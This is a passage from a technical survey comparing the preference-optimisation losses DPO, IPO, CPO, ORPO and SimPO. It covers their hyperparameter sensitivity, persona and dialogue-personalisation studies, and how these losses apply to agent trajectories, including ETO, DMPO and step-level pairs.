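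Meng and colleagues took care over tuning. They warned that earlier work had probably underestimated its importance, and they searched over learning rates and settings for every method. But the ranges they searched favoured some methods. For DPO they tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, while the best value for Llama 3.1 8B in the later study was 0.003. For IPO the lowest τ they tried was 0.01, ten times the best value in the later study. ORPO kept its likelihood term after SFT and had no β to tune.

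The size of the hyperparameter search also differed between objectives. SimPO had 12 combinations of β and γ, IPO and ORPO had 4 values of their main setting, and DPO and CPO had 3 values of β. With four learning rates, a full search would have taken 48 runs for SimPO, 16 each for IPO and ORPO, and 12 each for DPO and CPO.

Extra attempts raise the best score partly through luck. If every run had the same true quality and the measurement error were 0.8 points, the best of 48 runs would look about half a point better than the best of 12. This effect is small next to the gaps of 2024. Searching in the wrong range lowers the score far more than making too few attempts, because no number of attempts there will find the best setting.

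The later study didn't tune the methods equally either. For SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested seven values of β with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, so SimPO had 7 runs, compared with 18 for DPO and 24 for ORPO. They also used AlpacaEval 2 both to compare settings and to report the final results, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

Their best settings show how badly a default can miss:

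| Setting | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO, τ | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| ORPO, added β | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| SimPO, β | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |

A β of 0.1 suits DPO for mathematics with Qwen 7B but is 33 times the best value for chat with Llama 8B. ORPO's best β varies 700-fold. SimPO's best β for mathematics was 20, the highest value searched, so the true optimum may be higher, which could explain some of SimPO's small deficit there.

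The low values of β and τ used for chat also help explain why the tuned methods perform alike. With τ = 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500, so at a margin of 50 its push to separate the pair is only 10% weaker than at the start. DPO's push with β = 0.003 is 7.5% weaker at the same margin, so the two losses are almost the same in practice. They differ sharply when β and τ are both 0.1, as in the browser pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues show mathematically that, among methods with the same kind of score, the gradient directions converge as β approaches zero.

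IPO's target therefore did little to restrain the policy in the chat runs where IPO did best. The learning rate and the single pass through the data must have limited the drift instead. A small set of persona pairs may need tighter settings, particularly if training makes several passes through it.

CPO has been tested less than the other four. In the 2024 comparison, with its likelihood weight fixed at 1, it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. On Arena-Hard it had the best score of all methods for Mistral-Instruct, 22.6% against SimPO's 21.0%. But Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard did not correct for length.

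### Twenty losses at fixed settings

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 preference losses, including all five objectives, without tuning each one. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on preference pairs drawn from its own answers to the training problems, then tested it on GSM8K. Each loss had five runs with different random seeds, which normally change the order of the training data.

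| Objective | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Comparing 19 losses with DPO at the usual threshold of 0.05 would give about a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, even though ORPO had the highest mean of all 20 losses.

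The experiment rules out a very large advantage over DPO for any of these losses at these settings, but a useful advantage of a few points remains possible. Li concludes that developers can safely use DPO and that the choice of loss changes the score by about one percentage point. The data don't support conclusions that strong, because a real difference may fail a strict test, especially with only five runs. Li also states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting one-point differences, which can't be right, because the standard error of DPO's mean is itself about one point and a four-point difference failed the test.

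The study is also a preprint by a single author, who found a serious bug after the runs. PyTorch's tool for distributing training data uses a seed of 0 by default, and Li's code didn't set a different one. Many runs that should have used different data orders were therefore identical. The paper reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same loss value in all five runs, yet it lists a spread in accuracy for all 20. Identical training and deterministic answering should produce identical accuracy, and Li doesn't explain the contradiction. If some of the five runs were copies, the p-values are unreliable.

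After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. SFT scored 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, with KTO between IPO and DPO. The bug therefore doesn't explain SimPO's poor result. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, which would happen one time in twenty if the methods were equal. Li did not retrain CPO or ORPO, so their scores still come from the original runs.

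### Why SimPO came last

Li trained SimPO with the TRL library's defaults, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token. To reach it, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. The gap is 6 to 40 times as large as those Meng and colleagues used in their four main set-ups.

Li says each variant ran with its published default settings, but SimPO's designers recommend a much higher β than Li used. For mathematics with Qwen 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a β of 20, 200 times Li's value, worked best. SimPO's loss of 11.5 points may therefore be due more to these settings than to SimPO itself. A rerun with β between 2 and 20 would settle the question, and each of Li's runs took less than half an hour on one graphics card.

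SimPO's lack of a likelihood term may have contributed to its low score. Four of the 20 losses have no reference model. Two of them, ORPO and CPO, include a likelihood term and scored above DPO. The other two, SimPO and its close relative AlphaPO, lack the term and took the last two places. In the corrected runs, SFT on the dataset's solutions beat every preference loss that Li retrained, so imitation evidently worked well on this task. ORPO scored within half a point of SFT, and much of its lead may come from the SFT part of its loss.

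The GSM8K scores in the 2024 comparison give mixed support for this. With Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues measured 28.1% after SFT. ORPO raised this to 42.2% and CPO to 33.1%, while DPO and SimPO lowered it to about 22%. They attribute ORPO's gain to its SFT term. With Mistral-Instruct, however, ORPO lowered the score from 40.5% to 36.9% and CPO lowered it to 38.7%, both below DPO's 40.3%. Mistral-Instruct had generated its own chosen answers, so training it to copy them may have helped less.

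### Model size and answer format

At 7 billion parameters, Li's ranking reversed and SimPO came first, with the same β and γ as before. The usual GSM8K score, which Li calls strict matching, counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. Flexible extraction looks for the number elsewhere in the text. The table shows both scores.

| Training, 7 billion parameters | Strict matching (%) | Flexible extraction (%) |
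|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO leads only under strict matching. Under flexible extraction, it is 4 points behind DPO and barely ahead of SFT. Li interprets SimPO's high strict score as a sign that training without a reference model teaches good formatting. But flexible extraction normally takes the last number in the output, so a model that scores lower on it may have kept writing after giving its answer.

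The 7-billion-parameter runs used an adapter instead of training all the weights, which could have caused the reversal. Li checked this at 3 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 6.9% and SFT about 18% with either kind of training. This makes the adapter a less likely cause, though nobody has trained all the weights at 7 billion parameters in this set-up. Li also didn't repeat the larger runs after fixing the bug, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is based on effectively one run of each.

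Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and tested it on GSM8K, which allows a partial check. After tuning, DPO and ORPO both scored 83.0%, IPO 82.4% and SimPO 78.9%. Their study started from the base model and used different training data, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But their results give no reason to expect SimPO to be the best at this size.

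Some reversals in ranking need no special explanation, because nearly tied methods often change order from one experiment to the next. In the chat tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the four objectives at 3 billion parameters and the lowest at 8 billion, but the differences were close to the measurement error at both sizes.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025), a larger study cited by Li, compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. That is about 200 runs per algorithm, enough for a much wider search over settings than Li's. All the runs used one model size, so the study can't show whether the ranking of the algorithms depends on size.

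The task matters at least as much. In Li's experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task they trained on. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, they differed by 0.54 points. SimPO came second there, so its training had evidently not damaged the model's general mathematical ability. Li thinks the choice of algorithm matters mostly on the trained task and when the format of the answer counts. However, format can't explain SimPO's deficit at this size, because strict and flexible scores were within 1.5 points of each other for every method.

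Results are also noisier for small models. At 3 billion parameters, the size of the model in the phone-agent comparison, Li's two DPO runs differed only in their random seed but scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A four-point difference between two objectives at that size could therefore be chance if each was run only once.

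## Persona and user-preference results in dialogue

Unlike the benchmark comparisons, some dialogue studies train models on the preferences of a particular user or character. Most use DPO. The broadest comparison includes four of the five objectives, but it covers emotional support, not personas.

### DPO and IPO with information about the user

Few-shot preference optimisation puts a few of the user's earlier choices into the prompt and trains the model to prefer the reply that this user would choose next. Each choice is between two replies, so four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. One dataset in *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) covers users who want either positive or negative reviews, and either concise or verbose ones, so a reply that suits one user is wrong for another, as with the two browser trajectories.

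The method uses IPO's squared loss but doesn't depend on it, and the paper names DPO as an alternative. An automatic judge preferred the personalised replies to those of an unpersonalised model in 87% of comparisons for synthetic users, and real people did so in 70%. Because the unpersonalised model had no information about the user, these figures can't show whether IPO was a better choice than DPO.

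Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, tested both objectives on data from FSPO. In their system, one model reads the user's earlier choices and writes a short summary z of the user's preferences. A second model, the generator, receives the request x together with z. The adapted DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x, z) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, z) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]).

The IPO version uses the same margin but penalizes its squared distance from a target. In both versions, the policy receives the summary and the reference model doesn't, so the starting margin is the effect that the summary already has on the untrained generator. In ordinary DPO on persona pairs, both models are given the persona, so every pair starts with a margin of 0.

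Suppose the browser agent's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected outputs are −48 and −28 without a persona, and −46 and −29 with the privacy-first persona, before any training. With the no-persona values as the reference, the margin starts at 3 instead of 0. With β = 0.1, DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.5, and the margin needs to grow by only 2 to reach an IPO target of 5.

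Chen and colleagues first train the summary writer by reinforcement learning and leave the generator unchanged. The reward for a summary is the negative of the loss. The reference model must not see the summary, because it would then give the same probabilities as the unchanged generator. The margin would be 0 for every summary, so useful and useless summaries would earn the same reward. An optional second stage trains the generator on the same loss.

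One comparison of DPO and IPO used ELIX, a dataset of explanations for readers at five levels of education. The training set had 20,000 examples, with four earlier choices per user. Both models started from Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of held-out pairs for which the system favours the chosen reply more strongly than the original model does without user information. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o finds the system's reply closer to the user's persona than the original model's.

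| Input about the user | Generator trained | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, IPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices, unsummarised | yes | 73.9 | 68.9 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| Summary from an untrained writer | yes | 61.6 | 62.8 | 40.4 | 45.1 |
| Summary from a trained writer | no | 71.5 | 69.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Summary from a trained writer | yes | 80.1 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

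With the full method (last row), DPO and IPO differ by less than 0.2 points on either measure. The win rates are uncertain by almost 5 points, so there could still be a modest difference. DPO's 5-point lead in accuracy with unsummarised choices is larger than the sampling error, but each figure comes from a single training run.

ELIX is also a weak test of the generator's loss, because training the generator raised the win rate only from 63.8% to 64.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from better summaries. On Roleplay, another of the datasets, training the generator with DPO raised the win rate from 55.4% to 70.1%, so comparing the two objectives there would have been more informative.

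### Rejected replies written without the persona

In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persona describes the character the model plays, such as a healthcare worker with a dog named Pedro. SFT first trains the model on two tasks, picking the relevant line of the persona and writing a reply. DPO follows, with β = 0.1. The chosen reply is the human-written one from the dataset, and the rejected reply is what the model writes when it sees only the conversation.

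The consistency score adds 1 for each line of the persona that supports the reply and subtracts 1 for each line that contradicts it, as judged by a classifier. DPO raised this score from 0.64 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.52 to 0.81 for GPT-2. The score somewhat favours the method because Li and colleagues also used it to decide when to stop training.

Replacing DPO with further SFT on the chosen replies gave Llama a score of only 0.44, lower than with no second stage. DPO's gain therefore came from the contrast with the rejected replies. Some conversations don't call for any persona line, so imitation alone may teach the model to give generic answers. CPO and ORPO include the same kind of imitation in their likelihood term, so this result is a reason to keep that term's weight moderate.

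The rejected reply is written without the persona to isolate what the persona contributes, but it does so only partly, because a model wrote it and a person wrote the chosen reply. Training can therefore widen the margin between the two by making the model's replies sound more like the dataset's. Consistent with this, BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the human replies, rose from 22.0 to 25.1. A cleaner pair would have the same model write both replies, once with the persona and once without.

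The contrast may also teach the model to bring up the persona even when it is irrelevant. In one published example, the other speaker mentions living in Florida, where there are many doctors. GPT-2, DialoGPT and Llama, all trained with this method, reply that they have a dog named Pedro. Both annotators gave all three replies full marks for persona consistency. A phone agent trained on similar pairs might open an incognito window for tasks that don't need one.

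This construction has another weakness for agents. If an agent without a persona usually takes the direct route in the browser task, the rejected trajectory for a utility-first user would usually be the same as the chosen one, and the pair would provide no preference signal.

A gain over SFT also doesn't guarantee that the final system follows its persona well. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), DPO raised the persona score by 12.5%, to 3.14, but the two baselines scored 3.80 and 4.92. The paper attributes the system's lower score to a planning step that makes the replies sound too deliberate.

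### Personas inferred from both replies

Most preference datasets record which reply was chosen but not what kind of user chose it. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to infer a persona for each reply. In one example, a user asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive. The chosen reply is a short yes, which suits someone who values simplicity. The rejected reply also covers packaging, which suits a more practical person. Given one of the inferred personas, GPT-4o picked the intended reply 91% of the time.

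Balepur and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with swapped labels, teaching it to prefer the rejected replies under their inferred personas. Such pairs seem easy to produce, but the model mostly did worse than ordinary DPO on a combined score for personalisation and quality. SFT on the same replies generally helped. The researchers suggest that a rejected reply can have something a certain user wants and still be a poor reply for that user, and that DPO also learns its flaws. They trained their final models only on the chosen replies' personas.

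The rejected replies' personas were still useful as a test. The researchers compared their persona-trained model with one that had gone through DPO without personas and saw a persona only at test time. With personas from chosen replies, the persona-trained model won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, averaged over judgements of personalisation and quality. With personas from rejected replies, it won about 59%. (The paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain for the second group, but its individual results average to 59%.)

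Ordinary DPO already moves the model towards what most annotators like, so a persona with common tastes is an easy test. When a phone agent is tested on two personas, the easier one is whichever matches its default behaviour, and averaging the two scores can hide a failure on the other.

In one study, ten students wrote their own personas for everyday requests such as planning a party. They rated the persona-trained model's replies as clearly more personalised and about equally good at answering the question.

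### Four objectives on emotional support

In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and KTO on the same preference data. The preferences concern which of eight support strategies, such as validating the person's feelings or making a plan together, fits the conversation. They don't concern personas, and the model receives no description of what a particular user prefers.

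The researchers expanded 100 conversations into 423 with a search that tried different strategies at each turn. A language model scored the results, and high-scoring replies became the chosen ones and low-scoring replies the rejected ones. The table shows each trained model's macro F1 score for selecting strategies, which combines precision and recall and counts every strategy equally. "Full" means training changed all the model's weights.

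| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen 2.5 7B, adapter | Gemma 2 9B, full | Gemma 2 9B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.3 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 33.1 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| IPO | 35.5 | 33.0 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| ORPO | 30.5 | 31.5 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 | 32.4 |
| SimPO | 29.1 | 33.4 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 35.0 |
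| KTO | 32.6 | 32.8 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 39.7 | 35.9 |

DPO has the highest average over the six columns, 31.8. KTO averages 31.6, IPO 30.4, ORPO 29.0, SimPO 28.9 and SFT 28.1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every preference method beat SFT, but the table has three exceptions: IPO with fully trained Gemma, and SimPO with fully trained Llama and Gemma.

SimPO beat SFT in all three adapter runs. This may be because an adapter limits how much training can change the model, which matters more when the loss has neither a reference model nor a likelihood term. ORPO beat SFT in every column, though usually by less than a point. It also had a lower strategy bias than SFT in every column. Strategy bias is the tendency to favour certain strategies regardless of the situation, a fault similar to an agent taking the same route for every persona.

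The settings varied widely:

| Setting | Llama, full | Llama, adapter | Qwen, full | Qwen, adapter | Gemma, full | Gemma, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| IPO, τ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ORPO, λ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SimPO, β and γ | 3.3 and 2.0 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.0 | 3.5 and 2.0 | 1.5 and 2.0 |

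The paper lists IPO's τ and, apparently, ORPO's λ as "beta". In the two runs where SimPO scored below SFT, the target gap was about 0.6 per token. That is within the range Meng and colleagues used, so an extreme target doesn't explain the low scores.

The researchers adjusted these settings for each objective but kept the learning rates (between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶), batch size and number of passes that they had used for DPO. This favours DPO, because another objective may need a different learning rate. Each score is a single figure with no measure of spread, so the comparison is weak evidence for any ranking of the objectives.

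### Objectives without a persona test

CPO is the only one of the five objectives for which a brief search found no test on personas or role-play. *CPO* (2025) is a role-play paper, but its method is Comparative Policy Optimization, a different technique with the same abbreviation. *GAPO* (2025) includes SimPO, ORPO, DPO and KTO among its trained baselines and describes them as role-playing methods, but neither SimPO nor ORPO has a detailed persona comparison like the one between DPO and IPO on ELIX.

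### How the rejected reply shapes what the model learns

A preference loss falls whenever the margin between chosen and rejected replies widens, whether or not the change relates to the persona. Suppose the chosen replies share a style that the rejected ones lack, and training raises the margin by 30 only by making that style more likely for every persona. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. The pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.05, which leaves little training signal for learning the persona.

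Including the same pair with swapped labels removes this shortcut. The change in style then produces margins of +30 and −30, and the average loss rises to 1.55, more than twice its value before training.

But the swap is only useful if each reply is a good answer for one of the personas, and the rejected replies that Balepur and colleagues used often were not. Pairs in which both trajectories complete the task come closer to meeting this condition.

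To test how the choice of rejected replies affects DPO, Zhao and colleagues trained adapters with the original low-scoring replies and with replacements that followed a randomly selected strategy. The replacements lowered the F1 score by 5.9 points for Gemma, 2.7 for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. For Gemma, the drop was larger than the 3.4-point gap between the best and worst of DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO in the adapter runs, so the choice of rejected replies can matter more than the choice among these losses.

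Their original pairs may also allow a shortcut. The chosen replies were longer than the rejected ones (29.4 versus 23.2 on average), so a model could lower its loss partly by writing more. The extra steps of the privacy-first trajectory could have the same effect in persona pairs without swapped labels.

### What carries over to agents

In the emotional-support experiments, DPO beat SFT with only 200 to 300 of the expanded conversations. But each conversation included about 19 rejected replies, so even 200 conversations provided almost 4,000. A few hundred hand-made trajectories with one alternative each would be a much smaller dataset.

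POPI's results also show why a test has to include what the model generates. On ELIX, training the generator with DPO on summaries from the untrained writer raised its accuracy at ranking pairs from 55.6% to 61.6%, but its replies suited users less well, with the win rate falling from 47.4% to 40.4%. An agent that ranks held-out trajectories correctly may likewise take the wrong action on the phone.

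None of these studies measures task success. The closest measure is Balepur and colleagues' judgement of reply quality, which ignored the persona. In their test on one dialogue dataset, both models had been trained with DPO, but only the persona-trained model received a persona. It lost 55% of the quality comparisons with the ordinary DPO model and won 21%. On a question-answering dataset, the two were nearly level.

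Part of that loss may come from how it is measured, since a reply tailored to one user can look worse to a judge who doesn't know that user. Checking the phone's final state wouldn't penalise the agent for following the persona. But a single invalid action can stop the agent from finishing the task, whereas a chat reply with one clumsy sentence is still usable.

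## Applying the objectives to agent trajectories

A model writes every token of a chat reply. In a trajectory, the agent's actions alternate with observations, which are the screens or messages that the environment returns. The five losses still apply, but developers have to decide which tokens count as the output and whether a preference pair compares whole trajectories or single actions.

### Leaving out the observations

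Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write a trajectory as an instruction u followed by actions and observations in turn: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on up to the last action. Its probability depends on both the agent and the environment:

log P(trajectory) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P_env(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

Here sₜ is everything the agent has seen before step t. The environment's part doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The observations stay in the input because each action depends on them, but a mask excludes them from the loss, leaving only the action tokens.

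Without a mask, the objectives would also train the model on the text of the screens, since a language model can assign probabilities to that text too. Suppose each of six screens in the privacy-first browser trajectory takes 400 tokens. A trainer that treats everything after the instruction as output would count 2,460 tokens, only 60 of them written by the agent. An averaged likelihood term would give the actions 2.4% of the weight and mostly teach the model to predict screens. SimPO would give each action token 41 times less weight than it would with a mask. DPO's reference model wouldn't solve this, since the policy could still widen its margin by predicting the incognito window's text better than the reference does.

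The agents in Song and colleagues' study write out their reasoning before each command, and the reasoning counts as part of the action. Much of a trajectory's log-probability can therefore come from text that never reaches the environment.

### One label for a whole trajectory

The simplest way to use DPO on an agent is to treat the whole trajectory as one output. With Δₜ = log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) for the change at step t, the loss is

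L_trajectory = −log σ(β [Σ Δₜ⁺ − Σ Δₜ⁻]).

Each sum runs over all steps of its own trajectory, so the two trajectories can differ in length and contain different screens. The same substitution works in the other four objectives.

Song and colleagues used this loss in Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). They first ran SFT on expert trajectories. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the environment returned a reward between 0 and 1. If this reward differed from the expert trajectory's, the trajectory with the higher reward was labeled chosen and the other rejected. After DPO, the improved agent could collect new failures for another round.

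The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), science experiments in a text environment (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). "Unseen" means variations that did not occur in training. The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
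| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, adding successful trajectories to SFT gained about 1 point, while ETO gained 12. ETO also gained 11 points with Llama-2-13B and 10 with Mistral-7B, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The ALFWorld gains are less certain because each test set has only about 140 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of around 4 points.

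ETO discards pairs in which both trajectories complete the task, but a persona dataset consists of such pairs. ETO's results therefore show that trajectory-level DPO can teach an agent to avoid failure, but not that it can teach an agent to prefer one successful trajectory over another.

### Steps that both branches share

Both browser trajectories start by launching Edge. Suppose this step consists of the same 10 tokens in both, and the remaining steps take 50 tokens in the privacy-first trajectory and 30 in the utility-first one.

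With summed log-probabilities, as in DPO, CPO and the original IPO, these opening tokens cancel out of the margin. With averages, as in SimPO, each of them keeps a coefficient of

1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|.

For the privacy-first pair, the coefficient is 1/60 − 1/40 = −1/120, so making the launch of Edge less likely widens the margin and lowers the loss. For the utility-first pair, where the chosen trajectory is the shorter one, the coefficient is +1/120, so training makes the launch more likely.

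ORPO's preference term also starts from averages, but the conversion to odds adds a factor for each trajectory:

1/(|y⁺|(1 − P⁺)) − 1/(|y⁻|(1 − P⁻)).

The sign is the same as in SimPO when P⁺ and P⁻ are equal. For the privacy-first pair, it changes once 1 − P⁺ falls below two thirds of 1 − P⁻, which can happen as training makes the chosen trajectory more predictable.

The table gives the push on a single token's log-probability for the privacy-first pair, with the log-probabilities of −45 and −30 used throughout. A positive number means training raises the token's probability. The last column adds a likelihood term with a weight of 1, averaged over the chosen trajectory's tokens.

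| Objective | Opening token, preference loss only | Token only in the chosen trajectory, preference loss only | Token only in the rejected trajectory, preference loss only | Opening token, with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | +0.038 | −0.038 | not in the loss |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | +0.082 | −0.082 | +0.017 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | −0.0008 | +0.0016 | −0.0024 | +0.016 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −0.012 | +0.024 | −0.037 | +0.004 (CPO-SimPO) |

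This effect is derived from the formulas and has not been measured. There are two reasons to expect it to be small at first. First, SimPO's total push on the 10 opening tokens is −0.12, compared with +1.2 on the other 50 tokens of the chosen trajectory. Second, a well-trained agent is nearly certain to launch the right app, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The gradient is therefore 0.05 when p is 95%, but it rises to 0.5 if p falls to 50%, so a downward push has more effect as p falls. The loss also pushes down more tokens when the shared opening is longer.

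When the same pair appears under both personas, the two examples push the probability of the opening in opposite directions. SimPO gives them similar weights at the start of training, so changes that don't depend on the persona almost cancel. This leaves a small incentive to make the opening less reliable for privacy-first users and more reliable for utility-first ones. If this happened in practice, the agent would fail more often at ordinary first steps, but only under the privacy-first persona, which calls for longer trajectories.

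A strong enough likelihood term counteracts the downward push. In the example, ORPO's own likelihood term is about 20 times as strong as the push on the opening. This margin shrinks when actions are predictable. With P = 0.95 for both trajectories, the likelihood term is still stronger at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.5 the net push on the opening is downward. In CPO-SimPO, the averaged likelihood term is only slightly stronger than the downward push. Making the trajectories equally long removes the problem. Lin and colleagues insert placeholder steps to do this, although equal numbers of steps don't guarantee equal numbers of tokens.

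Steps that both trajectories share after they split, such as typing the web address, have terms that don't cancel in any of the five objectives, because the agent takes these steps on different screens. For a privacy-first user, the trajectory-level loss makes typing the address more likely in the incognito window and less likely in the normal one, even though an agent already in the normal window still has to type the address to finish the task. A model that generalises between the two screens will cancel part of this effect, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

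### DMPO: discounted steps

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO's derivation covers only a single turn, where the normalising total Z cancels. If the KL penalty applies separately at each step, Z depends on the current state, so it doesn't cancel between two trajectories that visit different states.

ETO avoids this by treating a whole trajectory as one output, so each instruction has a single Z. But the best policy in that derivation reweights complete trajectories, including their observations. An agent can't choose the observations if the environment is random, so the derivation is exact only when each action has a fixed result.

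Shi and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the policy and the reference model reach each combination of state and action. This gives a single Z for all steps. It still appears once per step, so a six-step trajectory contains more copies than a four-step one. To cancel them, Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total reward by the sum of its discount factors. The resulting loss, DMPO, is

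L_DMPO = −log σ(β [Σ w(t, T⁺) Δₜ⁺ − Σ w(t, T⁻) Δₜ⁻]),

with w(t, T) = ρᵗ(1 − ρᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − ρᵀ). T is the number of steps, t starts at 0, and ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

If ρ is close to 1, the weights are approximately (T − t)/T. The six steps of a privacy-first trajectory then have weights of 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the four steps of a utility-first trajectory have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. A shared first step cancels because its weight is 1 in both trajectories. A shared second step has a coefficient of 0.83 − 0.75 = +0.08 for the privacy-first pair, so DMPO would make it more likely, whereas SimPO makes it less likely.

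Later steps get less weight, whether or not they express the persona. Clearing the browsing traces comes near the end of the privacy-first trajectory, so it gets very little weight, although it may be one of the steps this user cares about most.

Shi and colleagues say their derivation explains theoretically why length normalisation helps in SimPO, but the parallel is loose. SimPO has no reference model and no Z to cancel, and it divides by the number of tokens rather than by discounted steps. DMPO's weights also add up to 3.5 for the six-step trajectory and 2.5 for the four-step one, so longer trajectories still count more in total.

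"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" tests DMPO on the same three environments as ETO and reports that DMPO outperformed the baselines. The paper also says that no loss can exactly optimise the original objective in every changing environment, and describes DMPO as a good approximation.

### Comparing actions on the same screen

The alternative is to compare two actions at the same point in a task:

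L_step = −log σ(β [log(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − log(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s))]).

The state s includes the persona, the screen and the history, and is identical for both actions. Earlier steps are part of this input, so the margin has no terms for them, and it has none for later steps either. For example, on the browser's start screen, the chosen action for a privacy-first user is to open an incognito window, and the rejected action is to tap the address bar. A margin of 5 between them comes entirely from this decision, not from changes in wording at other steps.

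If both actions start with the same formatting tokens but have different lengths, averaging log-probabilities over each action's tokens still doesn't cancel the shared tokens. Their log-probabilities keep the coefficient 1/|a⁺| − 1/|a⁻| in the difference between the two averages.

It doesn't always make sense to judge a single step on its own. Clearing the browsing history matters much less if the agent used an incognito window than if it used a normal one, so the value of that step depends on an earlier choice. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) collects preferences between entire conversations and uses them to estimate the long-term consequences of individual actions. With step-level pairs, whoever labels the steps has to judge those consequences.

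A pair of recorded trajectories also gives only one clean comparison, at the screen where they diverge. Later comparisons need a new rejected action for each screen.

### Agentic-DPO: the agent's own likely mistakes

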